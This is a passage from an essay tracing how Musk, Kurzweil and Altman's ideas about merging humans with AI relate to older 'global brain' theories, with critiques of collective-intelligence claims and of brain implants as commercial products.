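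Ray Kurzweil's version was much less collective. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he predicted that people would wirelessly extend the neocortex with computing power outside the body, and would be able to back up their knowledge and download more. He expected them to face "a million choices", as they already did with iPad apps, rather than a single choice between being enhanced and staying as they were.

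Three years later, Musk described much the same arrangement, a digital layer above the cortex, though the likeness alone can't establish that he got the idea from Kurzweil. Kurzweil does have a documented connection to Subsense, which he now advises. At the event where the company introduced him, Oreskovic heard him say that the whole point of humans is to "expand who we are".

Kurzweil and Musk both want AI to be an extension of people, but for opposite reasons. In a passage quoted on Goodreads from his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil wrote that connecting the neocortex to the cloud would make AI part of people instead of a competitor. Publishers Weekly called the book's forecast "fanciful". In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil also wrote that "Artificial intelligence is not an alien invasion" and argued that it evolves from within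 humanity, like every tool since the first stick. If he is right about AI's origins, people have less need of an implant for protection and can treat the implant as one more tool they can choose whether to buy.

### Musk on factories, Google and Twitter

Musk has often described groups of people and machines as if they formed a larger being. On 7 September 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that any company is "essentially a cybernetic collective of people and machines", according to the transcript in The Singju Post. He said Google and everyone who used it made up "one giant cybernetic collective". He compared the users to leaves on a big tree and said they were all programming Google's AI with their questions and answers. He said the same of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram.

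The phrase doesn't always refer to minds. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's "Giant Cybernetic Collectives"* (2019) reported that Musk also applied it to Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, where 20,000 people worked with machines, robots and computers to build cars.

Musk went further after he bought Twitter in 2022. He called it a "collective, cybernetic super-intelligence" because of its "billions of bi-directional interactions per day". On 30 November 2025, he told the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath that he wanted the platform, by then renamed X, to come as close as possible to a "collective consciousness of humanity", which Business Today presented as his long-term vision for X. Over seven years his claim had grown from cooperation to intelligence to consciousness, each of which needs separate evidence.

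The interaction count is a poor measure of intelligence in any case. Ten billion interactions a day would be

10,000,000,000 / 86,400 ≈ 116,000 a second

A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each passed on one signal a second, the brain would have almost a billion times as many interactions as Twitter. But a post carries far more meaning than a nerve impulse, which is a reason not to compare the two by counting interactions.

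Joe Bak-Coleman, who studies collective behaviour, made a more serious objection in *On Elon Musk's Vision of Twitter as a Hive Mind* (2022). He points out that the neurons in a brain have identical DNA and live or die together so, unlike people, they have no reason to cheat or steal from each other. He thinks schools of fish and flocks of birds are better models, because their members compete but still act together. But those groups tend to be small or divided into smaller units, and each animal pays attention to only a few neighbours. Enlarging the network or changing how information flows through it usually makes the group behave worse.

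Bak-Coleman's objection applies to implants as well as to social media. In the 2025 interview, which The Singju Post also transcribed, Musk said that the better the flow of information between people, the more "the human collective will achieve". He said no one could build a spaceship alone, just as no single cell could. This is the bandwidth argument applied to a whole society. If Bak-Coleman is right, more communication can lower a group's intelligence, and a company that linked brains would have to decide who should hear from whom.

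Kamath raised a version of this problem when he mentioned the crowds in the film *Gladiator*, who cheer as men kill each other. Musk answered that those people had come to watch killing. That is true, but the crowd didn't lack information, since everyone in the arena could see the fight and hear everyone else.

### The biological bootloader

Altman's 2017 essay "The Merge" contains a phrase that Musk had used before him. In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that it looked increasingly probable that they were. Altman guessed that humanity would be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" unless it worked out how to merge. Musk repeated the image to Rogan in 2018 and added that people would eventually account for a very small percentage of all intelligence.

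Altman credits no one for the phrase, but he had co-founded OpenAI with Musk and very probably got it from him, directly or through people who knew them both. Musk had presented the bootloader as a fear, in a gloomy joke. Altman presented it as one of two possible futures, the other being the merge, and so made it a reason to act.

The bootloader image belongs to a tradition in which machines are humanity's heirs, rather than coming from the idea of a global brain. A bootloader finishes its job within seconds and the computer then runs without it, whereas a neuron remains part of the brain for as long as the brain works. The roboticist Hans Moravec called these heirs *Mind Children* in the title of a 1988 book, and Altman similarly writes that humans will be the first species to design their own descendants.

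Turchin and Joslyn expected strange descendants too, who might differ from the people of 1989 as much as people differ from viruses. But they thought each person's "creative core" would survive the change. Altman's essay describes co-evolution between people and AI but no collective mind, and he doesn't say which parts of a person would last.

### The Colossus and its unnamed relatives

Urban's Human Colossus is the part of the merger story that most resembles the global brain. Turchin and Joslyn called language a common extension of everyone's brains, an idea close to Urban's tower of knowledge. Urban describes people as nerves and muscle fibres rather than as cells, as earlier versions had, with the internet as the nervous system. He gives the Colossus "7.5 billion neurons", one for each person then alive, much as Peter Russell had matched the world's population to the number of neurons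 in a brain.

Yet Urban tells the story of the Colossus without mentioning Teilhard, Russell or Heylighen, and Altman names no earlier thinker in his essay. When Musk explained why he wanted a collective consciousness, he credited the comic novelist Douglas Adams, in whose *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* the Earth is a computer built to find the question to which the answer is 42. Musk concluded from this that the hard part is knowing what to ask, and he hoped a larger consciousness would ask better questions.

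The idea of a global brain could have influenced the merger story even where its earlier proponents aren't named. By 2017, people had been comparing the internet to a nervous system for decades, and someone could pick up the comparison without knowing where it came from. They could also arrive at it independently, since comparing society to a body is an ancient idea. The likeness between the two is best described as a family resemblance. It is weakest in Johnson's plans for Kernel, which concerned the individual brain.

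The table compares the main versions.

| Version | What joins | Reason for joining | What happens to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teilhard | Human minds | Evolution towards greater consciousness | They unite through love and shared thought |
| Turchin and Joslyn, 1989 | Volunteers' nervous systems | Immortality and further evolution | They keep their creative freedom inside a super-being |
| Heylighen and Bollen, 1996 | People and web pages | Better access to knowledge | They stay separate and share a memory |
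| Kurzweil | A person's neocortex and the cloud | Greater abilities | They choose their own enhancements |
| Musk's plans for Neuralink | Each person and an AI | Danger from a separate AI | They stay separate and restrain one another |
| Altman, 2017 | Humans and AI, by almost any method | Conflict between two species | They belong to "one team" |

### From an open network to a product

Teilhard believed that love would draw people together, but love rarely appears in later versions of the idea. Kurzweil has said that people with brains connected to the cloud will be funnier, sexier and "better at expressing loving sentiment", according to Noema's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us 'Godlike'*. He treats expressing love as one of several abilities that enhancement will improve. Musk has a darker view of what already connects people. He told Rogan that online networks succeed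 by stirring up the limbic system, and that the hate and fear on the internet are a projection of it. He called AI "our id writ large". If he is right, a faster connection to the same material may not be an improvement.

Ownership has changed as well. Wells wanted his encyclopaedia open to everyone, and people could strengthen a link on the web without buying anything from Heylighen and Bollen. The manufacturer of a brain interface can charge for it, update it and stop supporting it. *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026) asks what people will surrender when companies stand between their minds and their machines. Promoters of the global brain seldom had to answer that question, because in Heylighen's version no one controls the network.

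The reason given for merging with AI is now mainly competition. Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Musk still presents Neuralink as a way for people to keep pace with superintelligent AI that might one day go wrong. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on such AI, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment their intelligence. His wish is understandable if he expects them to face hard competition, but it is very different from the idea of humanity thinking together, because an advantage for one's own children is worth most when other people's children don't have it.

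Musk's billions of separate human-AI pairs might be less separate than they sound. If one company ran the AI, everyone would be linked to that company's system, and Musk's 2018 description of Google, with its users as leaves on a big tree, would fit the arrangement very well. The company would then own a kind of global brain.

### A new argument or an old hope

There is a good case that the companies have broken with the older idea. The global brain's supporters wanted people to become parts of something larger, while Musk's safety argument depends on their remaining separate. Supermen can restrain a bad one only if they can refuse to go along with him. Musk told Kamath that a person's right hand doesn't usually fight the left. That is true of an organism, but his plan for keeping the peace among people with AI depends on their being able to fight one another.

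The other case is that rivalry with machines has given people a new reason to pursue an old hope. In 2016, Musk hoped that people would be the AI "collectively". In the conversation with Rogan, he discussed the giant collectives that people already belong to, then the slow thumbs that limit them, and then Neuralink. Urban looked forward to groups that think together, and Merge Labs promises to bring people closer to each other. Like the founders, the older writers believed that evolution was heading towards closer union and that people who stayed out would matter less. On this view, fear of AI has attracted money to the project, which hopes of immortality and world peace had failed to do.

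Musk's safety argument for the implant would be the same without the idea of a collective mind, but it would lose its urgency without the threat of dangerous AI. That would leave a wish for greater abilities and closer contact. Kurzweil and Turchin had this wish without fearing dangerous AI, and Musk already pursues some of the closer contact through X, which requires no surgery. The case for merging is therefore mostly new. The view of history that makes merging look natural comes from the idea of a global brain, and Urban put that view at the start of his explainer.

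The idea of a global brain would matter much more if a company ever built the group thinking that Naam described. Linked groups would then face the free-rider problem that Heylighen and Campbell raised. Musk promised that unsent thoughts would stay private, and people would be right to insist on that, but this privacy would also let a member take everyone else's ideas and withhold their own best ones.
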